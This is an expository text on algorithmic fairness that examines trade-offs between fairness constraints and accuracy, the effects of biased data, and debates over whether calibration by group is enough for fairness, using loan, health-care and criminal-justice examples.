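The small drops in accuracy measured in practice are largely consistent with the proof that a binding constraint must raise the loss, because the proof compares a fair model with the best one possible, and a deployed model may be well below that level. When Hansen and colleagues corrected a logistic regression for mortgage approval, for instance, its accuracy rose by 3.5 points, which is more than equal opportunity takes away in the loan example. A developer who improves a weak model while making it fairer can therefore end up with higher accuracy.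 One who only improved the model would usually do at least as well on accuracy, so the constraint still lowers the accuracy that could have been reached, but a comparison with the old model doesn't show this.

Multiplicity matters in practice because of American discrimination law. A firm may be liable for a policy that disadvantages a protected group if it refuses to adopt an alternative that meets its business needs equally well with less disparity. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that, with some effort, firms can almost certainly find a model that is less discriminatory than their first one. That seems plausible when a model has plenty of room for improvement, but less certain as it approaches the best possible accuracy.

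Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, work out when different base rates rule out an alternative. They define a firm's utility as the true positive rate minus w times the false positive rate, where w reflects how costly false positives are. If group 1 has the higher base rate, a rule with equal selection rates can achieve a utility of up to

1 − min(n₁/n₊, w × n₂/n₋) × (difference in base rates),

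where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of people with and without the outcome. In the loan example, all four numbers are 1,000. With w = 1, the limit is 0.74, which corresponds to an accuracy of 87%. The lender's accuracy is only 75%, so some rule must equalise acceptance rates without lowering it.

But such a rule may require knowing who will repay. The best rule with equal acceptance rates that uses the records and group membership is only 71% accurate. The theorem refutes a firm's claim that base rates alone cause its disparities, but as Laufer and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that a usable alternative exists.

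They also prove that finding the least discriminatory rule is computationally intractable in general, even for a firm that knows the whole population. This hardly justifies not searching, because an efficient algorithm can get as close to that rule as the firm likes.

### What a search can find

Laufer and colleagues retrained the same type of model up to 100 times on the Adult data, each time resampling the data or changing the random seed, and chose the model with the smallest gap in selection rates on a separate set of people. The table compares the chosen model with the average retrained model on new data.

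| Model | What varied | Change in selection gap | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Training sample | −4.5 points | −1.1 points |
| Logistic regression | Training sample | −1.7 points | −1.9 points |
| Random forest | Training sample | −1.0 point | +1.2 points |
| Random forest | Random seed | −0.6 points | +1.3 points |

All four reductions in the gap were statistically significant. Random forests also gained utility, logistic regression lost some, and the decision tree's loss was not significant. These gains required only computing time, but for forests they are small compared with the gaps that fairness constraints usually aim to close.

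On the German credit data, the search found no significant reduction in the gap, which was small to begin with, and there was too little data to tell which candidate models had smaller gaps. The chosen model had the smallest gap on new data in 0.4% to 1.8% of searches, about as often as a model picked at random from 100 would. Even on the much larger Adult data, a search over random forests found the best candidate less than half the time. Laufer and colleagues therefore warn against punishing a firm for rejecting a model that later proves less discriminatory.

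A plaintiff has the opposite advantage, because a sufficiently flexible model can memorise existing data and appear both accurate and fair on it. Laufer and colleagues propose that courts ask whether an alternative model can reasonably be expected to do better on future applicants. A purely numerical test on past data cannot settle that question.

The law is unclear about how long a firm must search for a less discriminatory model. American housing officials wrote in 2020 that firms need not accept "materially greater costs", but in 2023 they said that some increase in cost would not by itself rule out an alternative. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) offers a stopping rule. The firm states in advance what it costs to train another model and how much it values reducing disparity. If a new model costs $100 and the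 firm values each point of disparity removed at $10,000, it should stop when it expects the next model to reduce disparity by less than 0.01 points.

The firm can't know this expected reduction exactly, so the method calculates an upper limit on it after each model. The limit holds with high probability even though the firm decides when to stop as it goes along. The firm can then show a court that further retraining would probably achieve little.

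Such searches reach diminishing returns quickly. If a firm draws models independently from the same process, then after 60 models the chance that the next one is the best so far is 1 in 61, and any improvement is likely to be small. On public credit and housing data, Hays and colleagues found that after about 60 models, each additional model gained only hundredths of a percent, and in several cases gains were extremely small before the tenth model. The guarantee covers only the training process the firm chose, so new features or a different type of model could still reduce the gap much more.

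### A frontier estimated from limited data

Many of the accuracy losses in these studies are close to the smallest difference detectable with the data. In the loan example, separation changes the decision for about 14% of applicants and lowers accuracy by 2.8 points. A lender that tested this on 2,000 new applicants would have a margin of error of about 1.6 points either way, and would need about 60,000 applicants to reduce it to 0.3 points. A finding of no statistically significant loss means little if the test set is small. Rodolfa and colleagues had between five and ten test periods for each programme, so the small size of the differences they measured in precision is stronger evidence than the lack of statistical significance.

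The model also comes from limited data. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, study what this does to a developer who wants a particular balance between two groups. They assume a linear model that has to serve both groups, and they measure unfairness by the difference between the groups' squared errors. The developer chooses a weight λ between 0 and 1 and tries to minimise

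λ × (error in the first group) + (1 − λ) × (error in the second group).

When a different model minimizes each group's error and the fairest model lies between them, changing λ from 0 to 1 traces the whole frontier. With a finite sample, the developer can only estimate the model for a chosen λ, and the estimated model will have a higher weighted error than the true optimum.

An estimation error can affect each group's error much more than it affects the weighted total. At the optimum, a small change in the model raises one group's error and lowers the other's by amounts that almost cancel in the weighted total. With λ = 0.5, for example, an estimation error might raise the first group's error by 0.010 and lower the second's by 0.009. The weighted total rises by only 0.0005, but the gap between the groups changes by 0.019. A developer can therefore get close to the intended accuracy and still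 miss the intended balance between groups.

Fallah and colleagues prove a limit on these deviations that holds along the whole frontier at once. The limit shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of each group's sample size, so halving it takes about four times as much data from each group.

Their results also help a developer decide which data to collect. If the developer already knows how the features are distributed in each group, it should collect more outcomes from the group with more weight in its objective or noisier outcomes. If it doesn't know this and the features predict the outcome very differently in the two groups, it should collect similar numbers of outcomes from each group. A lender in that position would need repayment records from about as many Green borrowers as Blue ones, even if most of its applicants were Blue.

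## What happens to the trade-off when the data are biased?

Most of the studies so far measured accuracy against recorded outcomes, and the test records usually come from the same source as the training records. If outcomes for one group are recorded incorrectly in both, a model can do well on the test by repeating the error. Collecting more data from the same source can't correct an error that affects all of the data.

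Data can be biased in several ways. With label bias, some people's outcomes are recorded incorrectly. With a proxy outcome, the records are accurate but measure something other than what the decision-maker cares about. With selection bias, a person's chance of appearing in the data depends on both their group and their outcome.

Suppose the lender's records wrongly list a fifth of the Green people who repay, chosen at random, as defaulters. Green applicants with a 60% chance of repaying then have a recorded repayment rate of 48%, and those with a 90% chance have a rate of 72%. A model trained on these records will refuse the first group.

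| Green applicants accepted | Correct decisions according to the records | Correct decisions in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Those at 0.6 and 0.9 | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| Only those at 0.9 | 74.8% | 71.0% |

The wrong rule appears more accurate on the biased records, and testing on a held-out portion of them wouldn't reveal the error. The theorem on unconstrained learning still applies, but it only shows that the scores will be close to calibrated for *recorded* repayment.

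### A calibrated score for the wrong outcome

This happened with the health-care algorithm mentioned earlier. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, had access to its inputs, its scores and the later health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one hospital. The algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs for the following year without using race, and the hospital automatically considered the top 3% of patients for its extra-care programme.

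The scores were close to calibrated by race for cost but badly miscalibrated for health. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. At the cut-off for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Both results hold because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this to barriers to care and to how the health system treats Black patients. In a simulation, they replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the gap in health closed, which raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

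They also trained three models on the same data, changing only the outcome each one predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores from each model.

| Outcome predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
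| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Selecting more Black patients would appear to make the model worse if accuracy were measured by cost, but better if it were measured by illness. The manufacturer confirmed the problem on its own data for 3.7 million patients, then tried predicting an index that combined health and cost. This change cut the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%, without any fairness constraint.

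Diagnoses also depend on access to care, so a count of chronic conditions could be biased. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore also checked laboratory results and vital signs. At the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

### When a constraint makes decisions more accurate

Changing the outcome requires a better one to change to. If the developer has only the biased records, a fairness constraint can sometimes do part of the same work. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove this for a simple model:

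1. Each group has its own best yes-or-no rule. The same share of each group falls above the boundary, where the rule gives a yes.
2. Each person's true outcome differs from the rule's answer with probability η, which is the same for everyone. The groups therefore have equal base rates, and the best rule is wrong equally often in both.
3. Bias affects only the disadvantaged group. Each person with a positive outcome stays in the data with probability β, or stays but has their outcome changed to negative with probability ν.
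4. The developer has unlimited biased data, can use group membership, and checks any fairness constraint on the biased data.

Suppose a new population has 900 Blue and 900 Green people, with half of each group above the boundary. Suppose also that η is 1/3 and that only a third of the Green people with a positive outcome stay in the data.

| Green people | Positive | Negative | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
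| Above the boundary, in reality | 300 | 150 | 67% |
| Above the boundary, in the data | 100 | 150 | 40% |
| Below the boundary, in reality | 150 | 300 | 33% |
| Below the boundary, in the data | 50 | 300 | 14% |

Both shares in the data are below 50%, so unconstrained learning rejects every Green person, and its true error rate for the group rises from 1/3 to 1/2. Scores of 0.40 and 0.14 for Green people would be perfectly calibrated on the data but far below the true rates.

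Equal opportunity prevents this. Positives go missing at the same rate above and below the boundary, so two-thirds of the remaining Green positives are still above it, the same share as in the Blue group. The best rule therefore satisfies equal opportunity even on the biased data. A rule that rejects all Green people has a true positive rate of zero for that group, so under the constraint it must reject all Blue people too. That would avoid 50 apparent mistakes about Green people but add 150 real ones about Blue people. Among the rules that satisfy the constraint, the best rule has the lowest error on the biased data, so the developer can find it without knowing how many people are missing.

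A developer who tested both models on the biased data would find that the constraint lowers accuracy from 70% to 66.7%, but in the real population it would raise accuracy from 58.3% to 66.7%.

The method works only if the Blue group is large enough to outweigh the errors in the Green data. If r is the Green share of the population, the condition for missing positives is

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β − η] > 0.

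The first term is the accuracy lost by rejecting all Blue people above the boundary, and the second is the apparent effect of rejecting all the Green ones. In the example, the condition holds as long as Green people are less than three-quarters of the population.

Blum and Stangl also allow negatives to go missing and positives to be mislabelled at the same time. With separate probabilities β₊ and β₋ of staying in the data, equal opportunity recovers the best rule if

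(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν)β₊ − ηβ₋] > 0 and

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − η(1 − 2ν)β₊] > 0.

The first inequality ensures that rejecting everyone doesn't look better than the best rule, and the second does the same for accepting everyone. If the disadvantaged group is at most a quarter of the population and η is below 1/3, both inequalities hold however severe the bias is, as long as some positives and negatives remain and some of the positives keep their correct label.

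### Why the choice of criterion matters

Other criteria can fail because the bias makes the best rule appear to violate them. The table gives the true error rate across both groups when the developer chooses the rule that is most accurate on the biased data. The second column uses the example above. In the third column, everyone stays in the data, but one in three Green positives is labeled negative.

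| Constraint | Positives missing | Positives mislabelled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.7% | 41.7% |
| Equal opportunity | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Separation | 33.3% | 35.4% |
| Independence | 34.7% | 33.3% |

The lowest possible error is 33.3%. A rule that satisfies separation can't reach it when positives are mislabelled as negatives, because accepting a mislabelled person counts as a false positive. The best rule then has an apparent false positive rate of 42% for Green people and 33% for Blue people. To equalise the rates, the developer has to make worse decisions about Blue people.

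Independence has the opposite weakness. When positives are missing, the best rule accepts 50% of the Blue people in the data but only 42% of the Green ones, so equalizing the rates means rejecting some Blue people who should be accepted. Mislabelling doesn't affect acceptance rates, because it doesn't change anyone's features. Blum and Stangl state that independence also fails under mislabelling, but this appears to be a mistake, because in their model it recovers the best rule under the same inequalities as equal opportunity.

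When separation and independence don't recover the best rule, they still remove most of the extra error in this example. So a criterion can be useful without matching the bias exactly, at least when the groups' true base rates are equal.

Developers can also give more weight to Green positives until the two groups have the same share of positives. Blum and Stangl prove that this works for either type of bias alone but can fail when both are present. Suppose a quarter of each group is positive and the features predict the outcome perfectly. If two-thirds of the Green negatives go missing and half the Green positives are mislabelled as negative, a quarter of the remaining Green people still have a positive label. The two groups already have the same share of positive labels, so reweighting changes nothing and half the Green positives keep the wrong label.

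Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, prove that the two inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient in Blum and Stangl's model. They also relax its assumptions by letting the noise in outcomes vary from person to person, as long as it stays below a fixed limit. A similar result holds for populations of any shape if the model can decline to decide about people near the threshold. It also holds for any class of models if small distortions of the probabilities don't change which model is best, and if positives and negatives are missing at similar rates.

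All these extensions still assume that the rule to be recovered satisfies equal opportunity on the true data. Sharma and Deshpande also say their models of bias are too simplistic to represent real historical and social biases.

Bias can recur over time or at each stage of a data pipeline, and it can eventually prevent a constraint from recovering the best rule. In the example with equal groups, suppose each stage mislabels a fifth of the Green positives that still have the right label. Blum and Stangl's inequalities imply that equal opportunity recovers the best rule after three stages but not after four.

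### When the features are worse for one group

Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, assume instead that the labels are correct and the base rates equal, but that the features distinguish people with and without the outcome less well in one group. They measure how well the features do this in each group with Chernoff information, C, which is larger when the people are easier to tell apart. The lowest possible error rate in a group is at most e^(−C).

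Their example is an exam on which scores have a standard deviation of 1. Half of each group is qualified.

| | Average score, unqualified | Average score, qualified | C | Best pass mark | Lowest error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantaged group | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.3% |
| Disadvantaged group | 1 | 4 | 1.125 | 2.5 | 6.7% |

With the best pass marks, 2.3% of qualified people in the advantaged group fail, compared with 6.7% in the disadvantaged group. Lowering the disadvantaged group's pass mark to 2 equalises these rates, but 15.9% of unqualified people in that group then pass, and its overall error rate rises to 9.1%. Raising the advantaged group's pass mark to 2.5 instead also equalises the rates, but increases that group's error rate to 3.7%. Dutta and colleagues prove that, when C differs between the groups, equalising the false negative rates in this way always makes decisions less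 accurate for at least one group. They measure both accuracy and fairness using an approximation based on Chernoff bounds.

Dutta and colleagues then prove that an "ideal" population always exists in which the fair rule is also the most accurate. In this example, changing only the average score of unqualified people in the disadvantaged group, from 1 to 0, would give the two groups identical scores, and a pass mark of 2 would be best for both. They conclude that researchers should measure accuracy on ideal data instead of biased data.

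That conclusion doesn't follow from the existence of an ideal population. If the average score of unqualified people were 2 instead, the best pass mark would be 3, which fails 15.9% of the qualified people in the disadvantaged group. So a similar construction can make an unfair rule look ideal. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that ideal populations aren't unique, and suggest choosing one close to the observed data. But closeness isn't evidence that the population is real. Since they assume the labels are correct, an employer who lowers the pass mark to 2 today will hire more unqualified people.

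Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness*, use a stricter definition. They call a population ideal only if the best rule is exactly fair whatever the costs of the two kinds of mistake, and they point out that equal Chernoff information doesn't easily translate into standard fairness measures. With one normally distributed feature, a population is ideal for equal opportunity exactly when three things match across groups:

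- the distance between the averages of people with and without the outcome, in standard deviations
- the ratio of the two standard deviations
- the base rates

The exam fails the first test because the distance is 3 in one group and 4 in the other. The loan applicants would fail the third test.

Dutta and colleagues' result on collecting features is more useful to a developer. A new feature makes a group easier to classify if and only if it adds information about the outcome to what the existing features provide in that group. Suppose the employer adds a second test, on which qualified people in the disadvantaged group average 2 and unqualified people average 1. The group's lowest possible error rate falls from 6.7% to 5.7%. If its qualified members must have the same 2.3% chance of failing as those in the other group, the error rate is 7.3% with both tests, compared with 9.1% with only the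 first. The second test improves accuracy with or without the constraint, and reduces the accuracy lost to the constraint from 2.4 to 1.6 percentage points.

### Experiments with known bias

To test these ideas, researchers need both the biased labels and the true ones. In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) simulated some data and also used the COMPAS data, treating its recorded outcomes as true and then corrupting them. They compared an ordinary classifier with three methods that push towards equal selection rates, measuring accuracy by F1, which combines precision with the share of positives found.

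When the groups had equal true base rates, the fairer classifiers were sometimes less accurate than the ordinary one when tested on the biased labels, but they were more accurate when tested on the true labels. This advantage grew with the amount of label bias. The result fits the calculation above, in which independence recovers the best rule when positives are mislabelled.

The COMPAS data have unequal base rates, so Wick and colleagues had removed some people from the test set to make them equal. When they left the base rates unequal, the fairness methods reduced accuracy on the true labels as well when there was little label bias, and improved it only when there was enough.

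Wick and colleagues next made positive examples from the protected group rarer in the training data. The two methods that enforced equal selection rates on those data overcorrected in favour of the protected group and lost accuracy as this bias grew. The third method's selection rates stayed almost equal because it enforced equal rates on a separate, unlabelled set of people that was free of selection bias. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Unlocking Fairness* (2019) called the assumption of an unbiased set a critical limitation and noted that it isn't obvious how to collect such data.

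Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, used more varied data, with five tabular datasets and two sets of medical images. They removed members of the disadvantaged group from the training data or changed some of their positive labels to negative, and left the test data unchanged. Label bias did more harm than underrepresentation, even though they sometimes removed the whole group.

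Ceccon and colleagues remove people from a group at random, whereas Blum and Stangl study underrepresentation in which people with good outcomes are more likely to be missing. Random removal leaves the group's true probabilities unchanged, so the main effect is less data to learn from. Mislabelling changes the probabilities that the model learns, and more data won't correct them. The finding therefore doesn't show that underrepresentation is harmless when it depends on the outcome. Ceccon and colleagues also call their test sets unbiased, but this means only that they added no bias. The original labels, including the COMPAS outcomes, may already have been biased.

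*ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) lets developers state how they think the bias arose and build that assumption into training. One experiment tested this on errors made by human annotators, using photographs of faces with the label "mouth slightly open", for which a cleaned set of labels exists. Training on the cleaned labels instead of the original ones improved F1 by 10.18%. Training on the original labels with an assumed pattern of bias achieved part of this gain.

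The cleaned labels still differed between groups, such as smiling and unsmiling people, so forcing equal rates would have overcorrected for the bias in the original labels. Few people would see an injustice here, but the same problem could arise with labels that affect people's lives.

### When the wrong constraint does harm

A constraint can lower accuracy even when the data are biased. In the original loan example, with a fifth of the Green repayers mislabelled, unconstrained training gets 73.0% of decisions right when measured against true repayment. Adding equal opportunity lowers this to 72.0%. The constraint corrects the Green decisions almost perfectly, accepting 304 applicants when the best rule accepts 300. But it equalises the true positive rates by refusing all 300 Blue applicants with a 60% chance of repaying. The true base rates differ in this example, and the best rule doesn't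 satisfy equal opportunity even with correct labels.

The accuracy argument for a fairness constraint therefore depends on whether the groups actually have equal base rates. Blum and Stangl say this assumption may not be realistic everywhere, but point to some crimes that different groups commit at similar rates despite very different arrest rates. Wick and colleagues leave it to practitioners to judge whether the assumption holds.

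The data sometimes limit how much bias is possible. If the original loan data mislabelled a fixed share of Green repayers as defaulters at random, that share would be missing from the recorded repayment rate of every group of Green applicants, even those with the best credit records. That group has a recorded rate of 90%, so at most 10% of Green repayers could have been mislabelled. The true Green base rate could then be at most 41%, still far below Blue's 63%, so random mislabelling can't explain the gap.

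If about two-thirds of Green repayers were missing from the data, the true base rates could be equal, and nothing in the records would rule this out. Ceccon and colleagues propose ways to detect bias from a dataset alone, but any such method needs assumptions about what unbiased data would look like, because the same records can come from a fair process with unequal base rates or a biased process with equal ones.

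Assuming equal base rates can at least lead to a testable claim. In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants had a recorded new offence. If the true rates were equal and the only errors in the records were missed offences, a white reoffender would have to be about 24% less likely than a Black one to appear in the records. Surveys of self-reported offending could help test this, although people may not answer honestly.

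A second measurement of the outcome provides more direct evidence, as the laboratory results did for the health-care algorithm. A developer can also have experts recheck a random sample of labels from each group to see how common errors are and whether they depend on the features. To check for selection bias, a lender could approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and see how many repay. The lender would lose some money to defaults and would still learn nothing about people who never applied.

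## Is calibration by group enough to make a model fair?

Unconstrained learning often produces scores that are calibrated by group, but a calibrated model can still treat a group very badly. Suppose the lender keeps its scores for Blue applicants and gives every Green applicant a score of 0.37, the share of Green applicants who repay. The scores are still calibrated by group, but with a threshold of 0.5, the lender now refuses all 1,000 Green applicants, including the 370 who would repay. Its decisions about Green applicants are correct 63% of the time, down from 75%.

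Ordinary training on the full records wouldn't produce this score, because using the records lowers the loss. But a regulator who required only calibration couldn't stop a lender from adopting the score.

### Redlining with calibrated scores

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, connect this kind of score with redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to people from certain neighbourhoods. They imagine a bank that wants to turn away Black applicants, who mostly live in neighbourhoods with high default rates. If Black and white applicants from the same neighbourhood default at similar rates, the bank can score everyone by neighbourhood, ignoring income and credit history, and its scores will be calibrated by race.

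The lender in the loan example could do the same. Suppose that, in both groups, 68% of applicants from the west of the city repay and 28% of applicants from the east do. Also suppose that most Green applicants live in the east.

| | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|
| Live in the west (score 0.68) | 875 | 225 |
| Live in the east (score 0.28) | 125 | 775 |
| Accepted using the records | 700 | 300 |
| Accepted using only the address | 875 | 225 |
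| Refusals among people who would repay, using the records | 14% | 43% |
| Refusals among people who would repay, using only the address | 6% | 59% |

An auditor who compared Blue and Green applicants with the same score would find identical repayment rates. The lender's overall accuracy falls from 75% to 69.8%, so it gives up profit to avoid Green borrowers. This is discrimination in Becker's economic sense. Corbett-Davies and Goel add that an inexperienced developer can cause the same harm by leaving important predictors out of a model.

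Checking calibration in narrower groups would expose the scheme. Among Green applicants with the best records, 90% repay, whatever their address. But to do this check, the auditor needs the records that the lender chose to ignore.

Coarse scores can also produce equal error rates. In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Reich and Vijaykumar (2020) show when calibrated scores give equal error rates at a single threshold, and use their method to remove the error disparities in COMPAS. In the loan example, the lender could start from the most accurate decisions that satisfy separation, then score each applicant by the repayment rate among people in their group who received the same decision. Blue applicants would score 0.82 if accepted and 0.40 if refused, and Green applicants 0.60 and 0.18. These scores are calibrated by group, and a threshold of 0.5 gives both groups a true positive rate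 of 72% and a false positive rate of 28%. Calibration by group is therefore compatible with both redlining and equalised odds.

Liu and colleagues conclude that calibration by group is an appropriate notion of fairness only where we already expect unconstrained learning, given enough data, to be fair. It can't resolve an objection to the Bayes-optimal score itself, such as that the score produces a higher refusal rate for Green applicants who would repay.

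### The case against equal error rates

Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and holding everyone to the same threshold, rather than replacing calibration with equal error rates. The resulting scores will usually be calibrated, but Corbett-Davies and Goel call this "largely incidental" to the approach's appeal.

The paper's main example uses data from Broward County, where police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. If society is willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime, the best threshold for detention is a 25% risk. The thresholds that equalise false positive rates with the least net harm are then 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (The paper assigns these thresholds to the opposite groups, but its account of the consequences only makes sense this way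 round.) White defendants with a risk between 17% and 25% go to jail, even though detaining them does more harm than good under the assumed trade-off. The change also frees Black defendants with a risk between 25% and 31%. If most violent crime happens within communities, Black residents suffer most of the additional crime.

This argument is based on the total gains and losses within each community. A Black defendant with a 28% risk is better off under the separate thresholds, and so are many defendants who would never have reoffended. Someone who cares mainly about wrongful detention could accept every number in the example and still prefer equal false positive rates.

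A stronger objection, from Corbett-Davies and Goel, is that a group's false positive rate can fall while its treatment gets worse. They gradually replaced the scores of high-risk and low-risk Black defendants with averages, discarding information about them. The false positive rate fell to the white level only once the scores were barely better than guesses, ranking a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender 57% of the time, down from 76% with the original scores. By then, the Black defendants still in detention were there largely by chance rather than because they were the riskiest.

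Heavier policing can have a similar effect. Suppose the police start arresting many more Black people for minor drug offences, and judges release them because they are unlikely to be violent. The number of harmless people in jail stays the same, but the number of harmless defendants grows, so the false positive rate falls.

Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) expanded the paper and extended its criticism to causal criteria. They simulated a college with a million applicants and places for a quarter of them. The college wanted both well-prepared students and more students from a disadvantaged group. They tested five causal criteria, including a causal form of predictive parity. For every policy that satisfied one of them, some other policy did better on both goals. One criterion, path-specific fairness, allowed only a lottery in which everyone had the same chance of admission. The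 researchers recommend that the college instead choose openly between its goals. That may require considering an applicant's race, which the US Supreme Court has barred colleges from doing explicitly.

### Hedden's coins

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden makes a more general case against most of the criteria. He asks which of them a predictor must satisfy to be fair to people regardless of their group. One example of a fair predictor that violates a criterion is enough to show that fairness doesn't require it.

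In Hedden's example, everyone receives a coin at random and then goes to one of two rooms at random. Each coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. The predictor uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. It ignores the rooms, and no other predictor could be expected to do as well. Hedden considers it perfectly fair.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
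| Coins | 12 at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 |
| People whose coin lands heads | 10 | 10 |
| People predicted to get heads | 12 | 10 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Success rate among those predicted heads | 75% | 60% |
| Wrong predictions | 20% | 40% |

Hedden lists eleven statistical criteria of fairness, and this predictor violates all of them except calibration within groups. The cause is infra-marginality, since Room A has more clear cases than Room B. Base rates can't be the cause because they are equal in the two rooms.

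Hedden also gives a separate argument for calibration. If a score of 0.7 corresponded to different probabilities in the two rooms, people using it would in effect treat individuals differently because of their room. He thinks calibration is probably not sufficient for fairness, and that violations of the other criteria can be evidence of unfairness. He also distinguishes the fairness of a prediction from the justice of its effects. City officials worried that a congestion charge hurts poor drivers can keep the charge and cut those drivers' taxes. Similarly, a government could keep a fair predictor and change the decisions based on it, or the social conditions behind them. Hedden accepts that this may be politically impossible, in which case there can be good reason to modify a fair algorithm.

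The example can't test calibration, because a predictor that reports true chances is always calibrated. It therefore doesn't count against calibration, but it also gives no reason to think that fairness requires it. Because people are assigned to rooms at random, with a million people in each room the mix of coins would be almost the same and all eleven criteria would nearly hold. Large gaps between large groups therefore need an explanation other than chance, though that explanation may be innocent.

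### Are people like coins?

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, reply that a defendant's score comes from what other people did, whereas the label on a coin describes only that coin. They compare two car insurers. One sets a driver's premium from the driver's own record, and the other from the accidents of people of similar age and gender. The second insurer makes the driver pay for other people's behaviour. Many philosophers think we have some duty to treat people as individuals, though other considerations can outweigh it. Viganò and colleagues argue that predictions from other people's data therefore need a justification, and that equal error rates could be part of that justification because they keep the harm from mistakes proportionate across groups.

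Viganò and colleagues claim only that Hedden hasn't ruled this out. Some philosophers reject the duty, and Frederick Schauer argues that even judging people on their own record relies on generalisations. Hedden also gives a second version of his case, in which an ordinary calibrated algorithm predicts something like reoffending and only the assignment to rooms is random. The algorithm can base its predictions on other people's data and still seem fair between the rooms. To resist this version, Viganò and colleagues would have to say that using the algorithm already wrongs everyone it scores. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why equal error rates between two arbitrary rooms would help.

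### Do calibrated scores mean the same thing for everyone?

Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, challenges the common argument that calibrated scores "mean the same thing" whatever a person's group. Hu's objection is that everyone belongs to many groups. In Hu's example, an algorithm gives a score of 8 to equal numbers of people in eight categories of race, age and sex. Among them, 80% of each racial group and each age group have the outcome, so the score is calibrated by race and by age. It isn't calibrated by sex, since the rate is 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women. For Emily, a 20-year-old white woman, the score indicates a probability of 80% based on her race or age, 67.5% based on her sex, and 70% based on all three.

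Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and they have not agreed on a solution. Hu argues that calibration by race shows what Emily's score means only if race is the right reference class for her, and that defenders of calibration assume that it is without giving an argument.

Defenders of COMPAS pointed to its calibration by race, but Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues report that about 55% of women with a score of seven reoffend, compared with 65% of men. Women with a seven reoffend about as often as men with a five. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) proposes measuring the degree of miscalibration by the difference between two groups' outcome rates at each score, which here would be ten percentage points for a score of seven. This is more informative to an auditor than a verdict of calibrated or miscalibrated, but someone still has to decide which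 groups to compare.

Hu says that only a perfect predictor can be calibrated for every group, because we could always define a group as the people a model gets wrong. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (2025) uses a weaker standard, under which the Bayes-optimal predictor is calibrated even for individuals. The two claims differ over which groups count. If groups can depend only on recorded features, the Bayes-optimal predictor is calibrated for all of them, because it gives the true probability for each set of features. Hu's objection still applies to real models, which fall short of that predictor, and a new feature could always separate people whose recorded features are now the same.

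Calibration by group can still be defended on more modest grounds. If a group's scores are too low, the lender mistakenly refuses or overcharges some of the group's members, and it can fix this by raising the scores. That is a good reason to raise them even if nobody can say what a score means for one particular person.

Other philosophers doubt that fairness requires calibration at all. Hu discusses an example by Benjamin Eva, in which an algorithm scores drivers by their risk. Among those with a score of 1 in 20, the true risk is 3.75% for young drivers and 2.5% for old ones, so the algorithm is too harsh on the old relative to the young. Among those with a score of 1 in 10, it errs in favour of the old. Eva concludes that the algorithm is fair overall because the errors cancel out. Hu replies that this does not help an old driver with a good credit record, whose disadvantage is offset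 by an advantage that other old drivers receive. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that we don't infer unfair bias from a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring, and that there is no reason to judge algorithms differently.

Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose a compromise criterion called Spanning. Every calibrated score satisfies it, but unlike calibration, it is compatible with equalised odds outside trivial cases. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argue that the moral case for calibration or equalised odds depends on how scores affect people's welfare. On that view, a lender and a court could reasonably choose different criteria.

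### Is fairness a price?

A. Feder Cooper and Ellen Abrams argued in 2021 that describing fairness as having a price in accuracy involves moral assumptions. Researchers still describe it this way. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (2026), for example, defines both an additive and a multiplicative "price of fairness".

The loan example contains at least one such assumption. The 268 extra loans under equal opportunity appear as a loss of 54 correct decisions because accuracy gives refusing a good applicant the same weight as lending to a defaulter. If refusing a good applicant were twice as bad as lending to a defaulter, the extra loans would be a gain of about the same size.

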